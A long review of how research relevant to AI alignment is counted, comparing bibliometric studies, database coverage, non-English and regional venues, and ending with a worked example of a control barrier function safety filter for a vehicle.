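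Much of what the AI safety community calls alignment falls under two types, control enforcement and undesirable behaviour. The most common type, noise and outliers, is ordinary reliability work of the kind Silva and Oduro put in another class. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take the spread of topics as evidence that AI safety continues older traditions of engineering safety. The list supports that reading, but the ranking partly reflects the query, because a search for "robust" was bound to return many papers about noisy data.

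Kasirzadeh reports that the 383 papers come from leading computer science conferences, interdisciplinary journals and established safety engineering outlets, and that about two-thirds of them propose or test a concrete remedy. So a search that goes beyond the conferences finds relevant research in outside venues. But the share of papers from those venues among the 383 may not match their share of the literature, because the review excluded papers too tied to one application. For example, it would probably have left out a study of how to stop a hospital's sepsis model from raising false alarms, though such a study is about making an AI system do what its users want.

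### Counts that fix the venues in advance

Silva and Oduro chose ten conferences beforehand and, instead of searching, classified every main-track paper from 2020 to 2025 that had a usable abstract. Provided the classification was right, they would not miss any of these papers because of unfamiliar vocabulary. They left out workshops, demonstrations and separate dataset tracks.

A language model first sorted the papers into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. Because papers dropped at this stage were not reconsidered, Silva and Oduro told the model to keep doubtful cases. It placed 3,172 papers in the safety class. A second, more detailed pass removed those in which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182. The yearly number rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

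To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a model from another developer on samples of the papers. With the samples weighted to represent the whole collection, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics in 98% of cases. They agreed in 85% of cases on whether the concern was central enough to the paper, but this agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. One of the two researchers then labelled the disputed cases and found 18 errors in the first pass. All 18 were papers wrongly kept, which the second pass could still correct.

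The study's design gives a reliable share for the ten conferences it covered but no information about other venues. Silva and Oduro report that 97.1% of the safety papers in their study appeared at the machine learning and language conferences and the remaining 2.9% at the three ethics conferences. The two figures add up to 100% because the study included no other venues, so the 97.1% is not the share of all safety research that appears at mainstream conferences.

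The 2026 count used the same approach for every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. It found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794, or 4.2%. Their share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS. The largest relative increase was from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and 457 were about alignment training. Only nine were about control, which here means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

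Links to a tracked safety organisation or funder were more common before 2026. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from the whole period had one, compared with 16% of those from 2026. If both figures use the same test, the share before 2026 was about a third.

The 2026 count and Silva and Oduro's study agree closely. The safety share for 2023 is 1.5% in both. For 2024 the shares are 4.2% and 4.0%, and for 2025 they are 6.1% and 6.4%, although Silva and Oduro covered seven more conferences. This is good evidence that the method gives repeatable results, but the two studies are not very independent. They used nearly the same four classes and closely related language models from DeepSeek, so they would tend to share any mistakes caused by the classes or the models.

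### The same papers under two definitions

Roytburg and Miller used a broader idea of safety. They compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept papers that matched at least one, and had a language model judge whether each paper belonged. This reduced 102,329 papers to 6,442. They called the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords "pure" safety, and another 609 matched both kinds. The collection lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which were not yet in the databases they used.

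Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers to their own collection by title, venue and year, so the two studies' definitions can be compared on the same papers. The studies mostly agree on ethics but not on safety. Silva and Oduro classed 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller's broad classification put under safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27.3% as safety. They put 31.0% under reliability, 32.1% under general machine learning and the rest under ethics.

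Most of this difference arises because Roytburg and Miller include robustness, uncertainty and verification, while Silva and Oduro deliberately put them elsewhere. Some of it comes from words with more than one meaning. For instance, Silva and Oduro found that papers on "conservative" reinforcement learning often use safety vocabulary in another sense. With the venues and years held constant, switching from the broad definition to the narrow one removed nearly three-quarters of the safety papers. Engineering venues would probably lose even more, since robustness and verification are among their most common subjects.

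### Why 1% is not the core's share

The 2026 count found 585 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2024. For the same years, ETO's Research Almanac lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total. This implies about 56,000 articles altogether, but that figure is rough because ETO has no country for some articles. The 585 papers equal about 1% of the implied total, but this is not a reliable estimate of the core venues' share of AI safety research.

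The 585 papers and the 56,000 articles can't be compared directly because they were counted using different definitions. A NeurIPS paper on making an image classifier resist noise could easily be among ETO's 56,000, but the 2026 count would class it as reliability. Comparing Silva and Oduro with Roytburg and Miller gives an idea of how much this matters. If every paper that met the narrow definition also met the broad one, and these papers made up 27.3% of the broad group, the 585 would become about 2,100, or nearly 4% of 56,000. This is only an illustration, because ETO's definition is different again.

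The three conferences are also only part of the core. ETO's corpus includes preprints that never reached a conference and papers from language conferences such as ACL, and the calculation counts these as outside even though they belong to the core venues. This overstates the outside share. ETO's false positives overstate it further, because they enlarge the 56,000 without adding any safety research.

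Whichever definition of safety research is used, many of ETO's 56,000 articles must come from outside ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Those conferences accepted 31,566 papers on all subjects between 2019 and 2024, so even if every one had been about safety, more than 24,000 of ETO's articles would have come from elsewhere. If ETO's classifier accepted one in ten of the conference papers, which seems generous for those years, the share from elsewhere would be about 94%. Dividing that remainder between other core venues and outside ones would require running one classifier on papers from all of them and sorting the results by venue. ETO has a suitable corpus, but it currently chooses between a paper's venues by alphabetical order and would have to change that first.

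## Work in engineering and applied venues

Alignment-relevant research has no journal or catalogue heading of its own, so nobody can look up how much of it appears in engineering and applied venues. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* makes the same point about AI safety, which has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main repositories. Analysts have to find the papers by their wording or citations, then check where they appeared. The results for the same venues vary greatly with the method used.

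### A Scopus search for two phrases

Azmi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on venues. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and analysed 608 documents published between 1995 and June 2025. They say these were the most cited publications, but don't report how many the search returned. The cut-off probably excluded few papers, because more than half of the 608 date from 2024 or 2025 and had little time to collect citations.

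Scopus gives each journal or proceedings series one or more subject labels, and every paper in it inherits them. Of the 608 documents, 163 (27%) came from a source with the engineering label. Azmi and colleagues report 14% because they divide by the total number of labels, about 1,130. Dividing by the number of documents also raises computer science from 40% to 75%, and medicine from under 4% to about 7%.

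Even the corrected figure describes sources and not the research in them. An essay on machine ethics counts as engineering if its journal has that label. A safety engineer's paper in a series labelled computer science does not. The list of the most active sources is more informative:

| Source | What it publishes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture Notes in Computer Science | Proceedings of many conferences and workshops | 50 |
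| CEUR Workshop Proceedings | Papers from many workshops | 31 |
| NeurIPS | One machine learning conference | 17 |
| *Philosophical Studies* | Philosophy articles | 12 |
| AAMAS | One conference on autonomous agents | 11 |
| *AI and Society* | Articles on AI's social effects | 10 |
| Proceedings of Machine Learning Research | ICML and other machine learning conferences | 8 |
| *IEEE Access* | Articles from all of engineering | 7 |
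| Communications in Computer and Information Science | Proceedings of many conferences | 7 |

The top two entries are publishing series that collect papers from many venues. Lecture Notes in Computer Science covers workshops from the safety engineering conference SAFECOMP, including one on AI. CEUR has published safety workshops held alongside the large AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI. The 81 papers in these two series therefore come from both outside venues and events that many core researchers attend, and separating them requires going through the volumes.

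Most of the 608 papers are spread thinly across many sources. Seventeen sources had more than three papers each and together supplied 190. The other 418 came from at least 140 sources with three papers or fewer each. The number of separate venues may be a little lower, since Azmi and colleagues list some conferences separately by year.

The twenty most cited papers also come mostly from outside the core venues. Two appeared at NeurIPS and two at the ethics conference AIES. The rest include articles in *BMJ Global Health*, *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles*, the *International Journal of Social Robotics* and a public management journal. The top paper had 104 citations, while Toner and Acharya report more than 6,000 for a 2015 paper on adversarial attacks, so the phrase search evidently missed some of the most influential work.

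### Papers that match by accident

One of those twenty papers, with 50 citations, reviews ways of using machine learning to estimate the state of aircraft batteries. It may have matched because Scopus ignores punctuation in this kind of search, so a sentence ending in "safe" followed by one beginning with "AI" counts as a match. Another paper presents the "Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI" (SAFE-AI). It is about helping people understand AI systems, so it may well be relevant, but the acronym alone would have been enough to include it.

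Accidents like these are a much bigger problem in searches for single words. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, searched 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for thirteen terms that an American standards agency uses to describe trustworthy AI, such as "safety", "reliability" and "robustness". They found at least one term in about 322,000 papers (14%), then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term.

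Roughly half of the 50 most cited papers containing "safety" were about using AI to make something else safer, for example by detecting whether building workers are wearing helmets. About a third of the papers containing "reliability" were about the reliability of something other than AI, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Some papers on "security" mentioned food security as a reason to monitor crops. Probasco and colleagues don't claim that the most cited papers represent the rest, but engineering journals in particular probably contain many papers that apply AI to older safety problems.

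It isn't always clear which "safety" papers are relevant to alignment. About a third of them dealt with autonomous vehicles, and if software drives the car, research on making the car safer is often also research on making an AI system do what its passengers want. A paper is a candidate if the danger it addresses is a bad decision by the software, rather than something like a worker not wearing a hard hat.

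### Papers that the phrases miss

The four core sources that Azmi and colleagues list (NeurIPS, Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, EMNLP and AIES) supplied only 34 papers, or about 6%. This need not contradict Silva and Oduro, who say that the main machine learning and language conferences host most peer-reviewed technical safety work, because the phrase search missed most of the safety papers at those conferences. Silva and Oduro classified every abstract from ten conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found 900 safety papers, while Azmi and colleagues found 414 documents in all of Scopus for the same years. Gaps in Scopus's coverage may explain part of the difference, but many authors who work on the safety of AI clearly don't use either search phrase.

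Outside venues lose papers too. Juric and colleagues, whose 2020 count used separately tuned searches for eleven topics, ranked journals by the number of technical safety papers they had published up to the end of 2019:

| Journal | Technical safety papers |
|---|---|
| *Expert Systems with Applications* | 249 |
| *IEEE Access* | 237 |
| *Neurocomputing* | 200 |
| *Information Sciences* | 199 |
| *Applied Soft Computing* | 154 |

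Azmi and colleagues found seven papers in *IEEE Access*, and Juric and colleagues found 34 times as many, although the Azmi search ran five years longer and most of the literature it found is from those extra years. Juric and colleagues found more because they searched for topics such as explainability, fairness and privacy, which authors in these journals can write about without mentioning AI safety.

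It is less certain how much of this work counts as alignment-relevant. The most common keywords in the collection include classification, forecasting, decision trees and fuzzy systems (an older technique that reasons with degrees of truth). Interpretability contributed most to the growth, so many of the papers are probably about predictive models that a user can read, such as a decision tree that shows why a bank refused a loan. Such models help people check a system, so the work fits a broad definition of alignment-relevant research. Much less of it would be useful to someone worried about a language model that misleads its overseers.

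Large journals also rank high in any count of papers. According to *A Scientometric Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Literature for Engineering Problems* (2025), *IEEE Access* publishes more papers on artificial intelligence than any other source in Web of Science, with 3,519 of about 159,000 (2.2%) between 2005 and 2024. It published 1.2% of the documents that Azmi and colleagues found. The comparison suggests that the 237 papers reflect the journal's size more than any special interest in safety, but seven papers are too few, and the databases too different, to conclude that safety is an unusually rare subject there.

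### A literature spread over 1,160 venues

Research on language models is similarly spread across many venues. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, searched Web of Science for papers on language models or generative AI that also contained a word beginning with "trust" or "ethic". They found 2,006, published in 1,160 venues, or fewer than two per venue on average. The number published each year rose from 3 in 2019 to 1,434 in 2024. "Health" and "education" were among the most frequent keywords, and the most cited papers discuss ChatGPT in schools, business and healthcare.

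Most of these papers are probably not alignment research. Only 68 had a word beginning with "trust" in the abstract, so the large majority presumably matched on ethics. Web of Science also adds its own keywords, taken from the titles of the works a paper cites, so a paper can match without using either word. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues reviewed the 68 by hand and found that 18 defined trust, each differently.

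The 68 papers yielded twenty techniques for making a language model more trustworthy. The most prominent were fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before answering. Developers would have to carry out sixteen of the twenty. These techniques are also familiar at the core conferences, so the applied literature here overlaps with the core in its methods but covers different subjects.

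This work is spread across more than a thousand venues, with one or two papers in each, so a safety researcher cannot keep up with it by checking contents pages every month. They have to rely on search, which has the wording problems just described.

### Reward learning in human–robot interaction

Citations can link related papers that use different vocabularies, because those papers may still cite the same earlier work. Toner and Acharya used this method in their 2022 study for CSET, which is now mainly of historical interest. Their data predate ChatGPT, and the tool they used, the Map of Science, has since regrouped its papers, so the clusters they described no longer exist in the same form.

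They began with keywords for three areas of safety: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of the keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then judged a random sample of titles and abstracts from each and dropped the clusters in which fewer than 40% of papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers. Three were about robustness (6,154 papers), two about interpretability (5,004) and three about reward learning (4,039).

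All three reward-learning clusters belonged to human–robot interaction. In the example of the chemical reactor, the designer could write down the reward $r$. Reward learning is for cases where the designer can't. One form, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from a person's behaviour $\pi^*$ and looks for a reward under which that behaviour does at least as well as any other policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

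Many rewards satisfy this condition, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. The method therefore needs further assumptions to pick a useful answer. Using people's behaviour to work out what they want is nevertheless central to alignment, and roboticists were working on it because a robot that helps someone in a kitchen can't rely on a complete written list of that person's wishes.

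Toner and Acharya were less comfortable with these clusters than with the others. Much of the work seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They were especially unsure about learning from demonstrations, in which a robot watches a task and tries to copy it, because many of those papers did not seem to be aimed at developing richer reward functions. They included it but called the decision borderline.

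Their brief also gives different relevance estimates in its main text and appendix for two of the three clusters. For the 1,352 papers on inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback, the estimate is 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix. For the 435 papers on people teaching robots, it is 62% and 59%. The smaller difference is within the stated margin of ten percentage points, but the larger one is not, and the brief does not explain it. About 2,900 of the 4,039 papers are relevant by the main text's figures, and about 2,550 by the appendix's. Either way, a large body of relevant work existed in a field that most people would not have called AI safety.

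A paper can be relevant to alignment whatever its author's motive, since a method for inferring what a person wants works the same way regardless of why it was developed. But motive can affect what the author tests. Someone building a helpful kitchen robot will want to know whether users like it, and may not test what it does when it has inferred the wrong reward, which a reader worried about misspecified goals will want to know.

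The most cited work in the three clusters is a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations, published in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. The next two are founding papers on inverse reinforcement learning, published at ICML in 2000 and 2004. Toner and Acharya did not break the clusters down by venue, so their study doesn't show how many of the 4,039 papers appeared outside the core venues.

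Their method was good at finding topics that a word search handles badly. For example, one of the robustness clusters contained 781 papers on testing and verifying machine learning systems, and verification was the topic that Juric and colleagues had to drop.

But the rule that half of a cluster's papers must be about AI probably excluded a lot of engineering. A cluster on constrained control would contain many papers about motors and chemical plants that involve no learning, so it would fail no matter how relevant its other papers were. The rule even excluded a cluster containing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned worries about AI into technical problems. Toner and Acharya noticed that cluster by chance and described it in an appendix.

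### Catalogues that leave applied work out

A newer and larger collection of AI safety papers is further removed from applied venues. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Their safety collection combines the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research. They again excluded papers specific to one application, giving safe AI for electrical grids as an example.

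More than three-quarters of the papers in the collection came from sources chosen for their connection with AI safety, and this selection method excluded the grid paper. The collection is therefore not good evidence that power engineers contribute little to AI safety, since their work could be missing because of how the sources were chosen.

The free catalogues OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover enough journals to support a better count, but no published study seems to have used them to break safety research down by venue. Roytburg and Miller used both, but only to fill in missing abstracts for papers from the twelve conferences they had already chosen.

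### How wording hides a paper

A few examples show why these papers are hard to find. They aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common such papers are.

*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026, *IEEE Access*) examines what kinds of risk the leading institutions study. From 9,439 papers on generative AI written between January 2020 and March 2025, the researchers selected 1,178 on risk and reliability. They compared the output of five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, with that of six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on the period before a model's release, especially on alignment and testing. The paper is clearly of interest to the safety community and is easy to find by keyword, since "AI safety" is among its keywords, but someone who looks for papers conference by conference would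 miss it.

Applied papers are more likely to go unnoticed. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues list *When ChatGPT Gives Incorrect Answers*, a study of how inaccurate information from generative AI affects travel decisions. An alignment researcher would probably call this hallucination, meaning a model's confident false statements, or overreliance by users. The title uses neither word, and its other main term is "tourism". The search by Azmi and colleagues did find *AI Chatbots Not Yet Ready for Clinical Use*, from the journal *Frontiers in Digital Health*. Its title contains neither of their search phrases, so it must have matched on its abstract or keywords. The search would have missed the paper if its abstract and keywords had described the danger only as a risk to patients.

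Robotics has a whole line of related research under a different name. Roboticists study how to make a robot's movements "legible", meaning that people nearby can tell what it will do next. Like interpretability research, this work aims to let people anticipate a system's behaviour, but it concerns what an observer can see rather than what happens inside the model. Toner and Acharya excluded a cluster of 539 papers that included such work because they judged only 16% of the cluster relevant. This was reasonable for a study of whole clusters, but it left out about 86 papers that met their own test of relevance and that a search for "interpretability" could easily miss.

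## Regional and non-English publishing and what the databases leave out

Counts by country are the most common evidence on how much AI safety research comes from outside North America and Europe. ETO's Research Almanac lists these ten countries first for 2019 to 2024:

| Country | AI safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% |
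| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 2% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 2% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 2% |

An article counts towards a country's total if at least one author is affiliated with an organisation there. A paper by a team from Texas and Tokyo therefore adds one to both the American and Japanese totals. Where an article was published doesn't affect the count, so all of India's 2,327 articles could in principle have appeared at American conferences.

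India's output grew 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, to nearly sixteen times its 2019 level, but it started from very little. If both countries had grown at a steady yearly rate, India's yearly output would have risen from about 65 articles to about 1,025 and the United States' from about 1,500 to about 2,500, an increase of roughly a thousand articles each.

Thousands of records probably don't give an author's country, so ETO includes those articles in the world total but can't assign them to a country. The ten totals add up to about 31,800, out of roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. No country outside those ten published more than Japan, so it would take about 26 more countries as productive as Japan to account for the rest, which is less likely than missing country data.

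Azmi and colleagues searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI". They attribute about 2% of their 608 documents to Africa (roughly twelve) and about 1% to Latin America (roughly six), and no country in either region is in the top ten. These shares also depend on where each document's authors work. Azmi and colleagues call Southeast Asia's contribution negligible, although their table lists 17 documents from Singapore, more than the 10 from Japan.

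The choice of search phrase seems to affect some countries' counts more than others. Azmi and colleagues found 4.6 American documents for every Chinese one, while ETO, which uses a much broader definition, has 1.7. Differences between the two databases may explain part of the gap, but researchers in China evidently do plenty of work that fits ETO's definition without using either phrase.

### The English filter

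ETO counts an article only if it has an English title or abstract. In ETO's full corpus, which covers all subjects, 68% of articles have an English title and 41% have an English abstract, so at least 68% pass the filter. But at least 27% have an English title and no English abstract, so the classifiers have little more than a title to work with. That would often be too little to classify a paper like the one on the chemical reactor, whose title mentions only constraints and control. Recent AI papers may well have fuller records than the corpus as a whole.

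Many journals that publish in Chinese or Portuguese also print an English abstract, and their papers count as English-language articles in ETO's table because the filter doesn't check the language of the article itself.

Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, examined the same problem in one of ETO's sources. OpenAlex works out an article's language from its abstract, or its title if there is no abstract. Fourteen people checked these labels against the full texts of articles from 2000 to 2020 and found that 14.7% were wrong. OpenAlex's labels put 75% of its articles in English, but the corrected figure was 68%, compared with 96% in Web of Science. Céspedes and colleagues estimate that OpenAlex labels about 5.5 million Chinese articles as English.

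Such estimates depend on a small number of hand-checked papers. Céspedes and colleagues also estimated that 3.6 million Korean articles are labelled as English. But in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) found few wrong labels among papers from South Korean institutions and many more among papers from Indonesian ones. They could check only papers whose records named an institution, which may explain the disagreement. The review *OpenAlex* (2025) cites another study that found no clear difference in how accurately OpenAlex and Web of Science identify languages.

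The English filter therefore probably excludes less regional work than its name suggests. The selective databases are of little help in finding the work it does exclude. According to *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020), 90% of Scopus documents and 96% of those in a Web of Science collection were in English. Only 21% of the non-English documents in Scopus had a match in the Web of Science collection. This collection left out an index of newer journals, which presumably contains more work in other languages.

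### China's missing journals

The largest known gap is in Chinese-language journals. CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains that CSET added China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's biggest bibliographic database, to its corpus because the place and language of publication matter when counting AI papers. Toner and Acharya's 2022 study used a corpus that included CNKI.

ETO says that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. It warns that many Chinese papers are available only in journals its sources don't cover, and asks readers to treat its figures for China with particular care.

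OpenAlex is on ETO's list but cannot fill the gap. Its count of papers from China rose until 2011, when it matched the American total, and then fell steeply until 2016. Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth over the same years. Zheng and colleagues first suspected that OpenAlex had wrongly placed foreign institutions in China, but when they checked the 50 largest institutions that had papers in 2011 and none in 2016, all were Chinese.

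The explanation was CNKI, which supplied 60% to 70% of the Chinese papers that OpenAlex labelled as English from 2003 to 2011. Its share fell to 35% in 2014 and under 2% in 2016. Zheng and colleagues checked 736 of the papers labelled as English and found that 700 were in Chinese. They suspect that CNKI restricted access from abroad, which stopped OpenAlex, or the catalogue it grew out of, from collecting the records automatically, but they could not confirm this without access to either organisation's systems.

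The collapse was over by 2016, so it can't explain why ETO's total for China grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024. But that total counts papers by Chinese authors that appeared in ETO's sources. It is very weak evidence about Chinese-language journals, which could have grown faster or slower without changing the table.

### African journals in four databases

For Africa, more of the papers are catalogued, but their records are often too incomplete to use. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck (2024), in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, combined four databases' lists of African journals and searched each database for every journal on the combined list. OpenAlex had 3,511 of these journals, African Journals Online 739, Scopus 589 and Web of Science 434. African Journals Online is a platform set up in 1998 to make the continent's journals easier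 to find.

Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck used DOIs, permanent identifiers that publishers register for papers, to check which African Journals Online articles were in OpenAlex. OpenAlex contained 98% of the articles that had DOIs. But 54% of the platform's articles, about 110,000, had no DOI, so this method could not show whether OpenAlex included them.

The articles that only OpenAlex holds have much poorer records than those that Scopus or Web of Science also cover:

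| Information in the OpenAlex record | Also in Scopus or Web of Science | Only in OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 93% | 62% |
| Authors' affiliations | 84% | 55% |
| Link to a known institution | 82% | 37% |
| References | 85% | 31% |
| Number of articles | 306,216 | 584,977 |

Each missing item can exclude a paper from a different kind of study. A classifier has trouble recognising a safety paper without an abstract, a paper without an affiliation can't be counted in a country table, and a paper without references can't be grouped in the Map of Science. A paper on safe robot control in a Nigerian journal could be in OpenAlex and still be absent from every count in this field. The percentages cover all subjects from 1996 to 2022, and the records for recent AI papers may be more complete.

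If database records for papers in regional journals lack affiliations more often than those for papers at large conferences, country totals will understate the output of countries whose researchers rely on those journals. How much this lowers Africa's 2% is unknown. Azmi and colleagues used Scopus, where 95% of articles in African journals have affiliations, so the more likely problem is that Scopus doesn't index some African journals at all.

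In *A small step towards the epistemic decentralization of science* (2025), Alonso-Álvarez matched African Journals Online to OpenAlex to find out where the journals' authors worked, and concluded that the journals serve both regional and international researchers. A count of papers in African journals would therefore include some work from elsewhere.

Using a regional database doesn't remove the bias. In *Exploring research quality and journal representation* (2024), Alonso-Álvarez found that African Journals Online, like Scopus and Web of Science, favours certain countries, research areas and languages. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck add that the database has few journals in local languages and a limited search function, which would make it hard to search for work on AI.

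Latin American journals are easier to study. Céspedes and colleagues found that OpenAlex's labels for Spanish and Portuguese were right more than 90% of the time, which they suggest reflects the region's strong public repositories, such as SciELO and Redalyc. If those journals publish much alignment-relevant work, OpenAlex is a reasonable place to look for it. Papers in Indonesian make up over 1% of OpenAlex but are almost absent from Web of Science.

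### What the missing papers might contain

These coverage studies are about research in general. They show that the databases miss papers, but not that the missing papers include much work on making AI systems behave as intended.

While CNKI was still in their corpus, Toner and Acharya checked informally whether their search had missed Chinese-language research. They translated their English keywords, such as "reward learning" and "human feedback", into Chinese and looked for more groups of related papers in which a high proportion used the Chinese terms. They found none, and inferred that Chinese researchers either publish on these topics in English or cite enough English-language work to be included in the groups already found.

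This is decent evidence against a large, separate Chinese literature on these topics before 2022, but much weaker evidence about individual papers. If Toner and Acharya applied the 5% threshold from their English search to the Chinese terms, they could have missed 80 relevant Chinese papers in a group of 2,000, or 4%. Translated keywords, like English ones, also miss papers that use other terms. Nobody can repeat the check on ETO's current corpus without CNKI.

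Chinese authors may publish relatively little on safety compared with their output in AI research as a whole. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses OpenAlex to estimate each country's share of AI papers. China's share rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to under 25%. In ETO's table of safety research, however, China is well behind the United States.

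The missing journals do not easily explain this contrast, because Hung's data come from OpenAlex and have much the same gap. The two sources do cover different years and assign credit differently. Hung divides the credit for a paper among its authors' countries, while ETO gives each country full credit. Even so, researchers in China probably devote a smaller share of their AI work to the topics that ETO counts as safety. Toner and Acharya found rapid growth in Chinese research on robustness but much less activity in interpretability.

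The gap could still be large because CNKI itself is large. East View, which distributes CNKI in the United States, reported in its *China Research Spotlight* that researchers produced over 4,700 AI-related publications in June 2021. At that rate, CNKI would add about 56,000 a year. If the share about safety were 2%, as ETO found in its own corpus, CNKI would add about 1,100 safety papers a year, as many as ETO's table gives for China in an average year.

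This calculation is very rough. A distributor has an interest in making its database look large, one month may not be typical, and some of the papers may also be in ETO's sources. Hung's figures suggest that 2% is too high for China. But even if the true rate were 0.4%, ETO would be missing over 200 papers a year.

There is even less evidence for other regions. Azmi and colleagues' own study is one definite example of AI safety work in a regional venue, published in October 2025 in Malaysia's *Mathematical Sciences and Informatics Journal*. It maps the field and doesn't offer a way to align a model.

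### An audit of one Brazilian conference

Going through a regional venue paper by paper can replace such guesses with evidence. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* did this for Brazil's main AI conference. The researchers used DBLP, a catalogue of computer science publications, to list all 1,066 papers from 2015 to 2025. They then downloaded the papers by hand through their institutions' subscriptions and obtained all but 20.

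The researchers used a Brazilian language model to record the author institutions, main research area and detailed keywords for each of the conference's papers. Machine learning, language processing and computer vision make up about half the papers. Work on large language models rose from nothing before 2020 to 19% of papers in 2024. The keywords for Portuguese and Brazilian Portuguese appear 75 times in total, which fits the researchers' view that the conference takes work on Portuguese that larger international venues are unlikely to accept. The most cited paper, with 1,008 citations, introduced BERTimbau, a language model for Brazilian Portuguese.

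The audit also recorded where the authors work, so this is the one venue whose country can be compared with its authors' countries. The ten universities with the most papers are all Brazilian and public, and 13% of papers have at least one co-author from abroad. BRACIS is therefore regional in both authorship and location, unlike many of the African journals.

BRACIS also shows how a regional venue's papers can be in a database without the venue appearing in a count of sources. Since 2020, Springer has published BRACIS papers in Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence, part of the series that tops Azmi and colleagues' list of sources. Some of the 50 papers they found in that series could have come from BRACIS, but the series name would not identify them as Brazilian.

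Readers without a subscription will also find few BRACIS papers on arXiv. Only 7.4% have a preprint there, whereas more than half of the submissions to ICML in 2023 were posted before reviewing ended. A count that relied on preprints would therefore miss nearly all BRACIS papers.

The research areas named in the study include AI ethics and reinforcement learning but not safety or alignment, so its breakdown by area doesn't show how much of the work is alignment-relevant. Its method could be used to find out, since the researchers have released their data and programs. Someone could use a model to classify each paper by whether it helps an AI system do what its designers or users intend. If 2% of the papers qualified, there would be about 21. The model would probably select some irrelevant papers too, but a person could read all the selected papers in a few days.

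Auditing a Chinese or Indonesian journal in the same way would also require readers who know the language, and for journals available only through CNKI, they would first need access to the papers.

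## Whether engineering methods carry over to language models

Searching unfamiliar journals is worthwhile only if the methods in them work on today's AI systems, many of which are language models. Engineers developed most of those methods for machines whose physics they could describe with equations, and nobody has comparable equations for how a language model will behave. Learning a goal from human feedback, an idea with roots in robotics, has nevertheless become a standard part of training chat models. The mathematical guarantees of control engineering have so far carried over only in much weaker forms.

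### A vehicle and a wall

A safety filter monitors what a system is about to do and changes the action only when it would lead to a failure. *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents one for motor racing that alters the human driver's actions as little as possible. Many attempts to put filters on language models use a tool called a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues give an overview of its theory for engineers in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019).

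Suppose a vehicle is at position $x$ on a straight track, in metres, and there is a wall at 10. A controller chooses the velocity $u$, so $dx/dt = u$. The safety margin is the distance to the wall, $h = 10 - x$, and the vehicle is safe as long as $h \ge 0$. The filter lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as the wall gets closer:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -0.5\,h.$$

Since $dh/dt = -u$, this is the same as

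$$u \le 0.5\,(10 - x).$$

At $x = 2$ the limit is 4 metres per second, so the filter leaves a requested velocity of 3 unchanged. At $x = 8$ the limit is 1, so the filter reduces the same request to 1. At the requested velocity, the vehicle would hit the wall two-thirds of a second later. The filter keeps the margin after $t$ seconds at or above $2e^{-0.5t}$, which never reaches zero.

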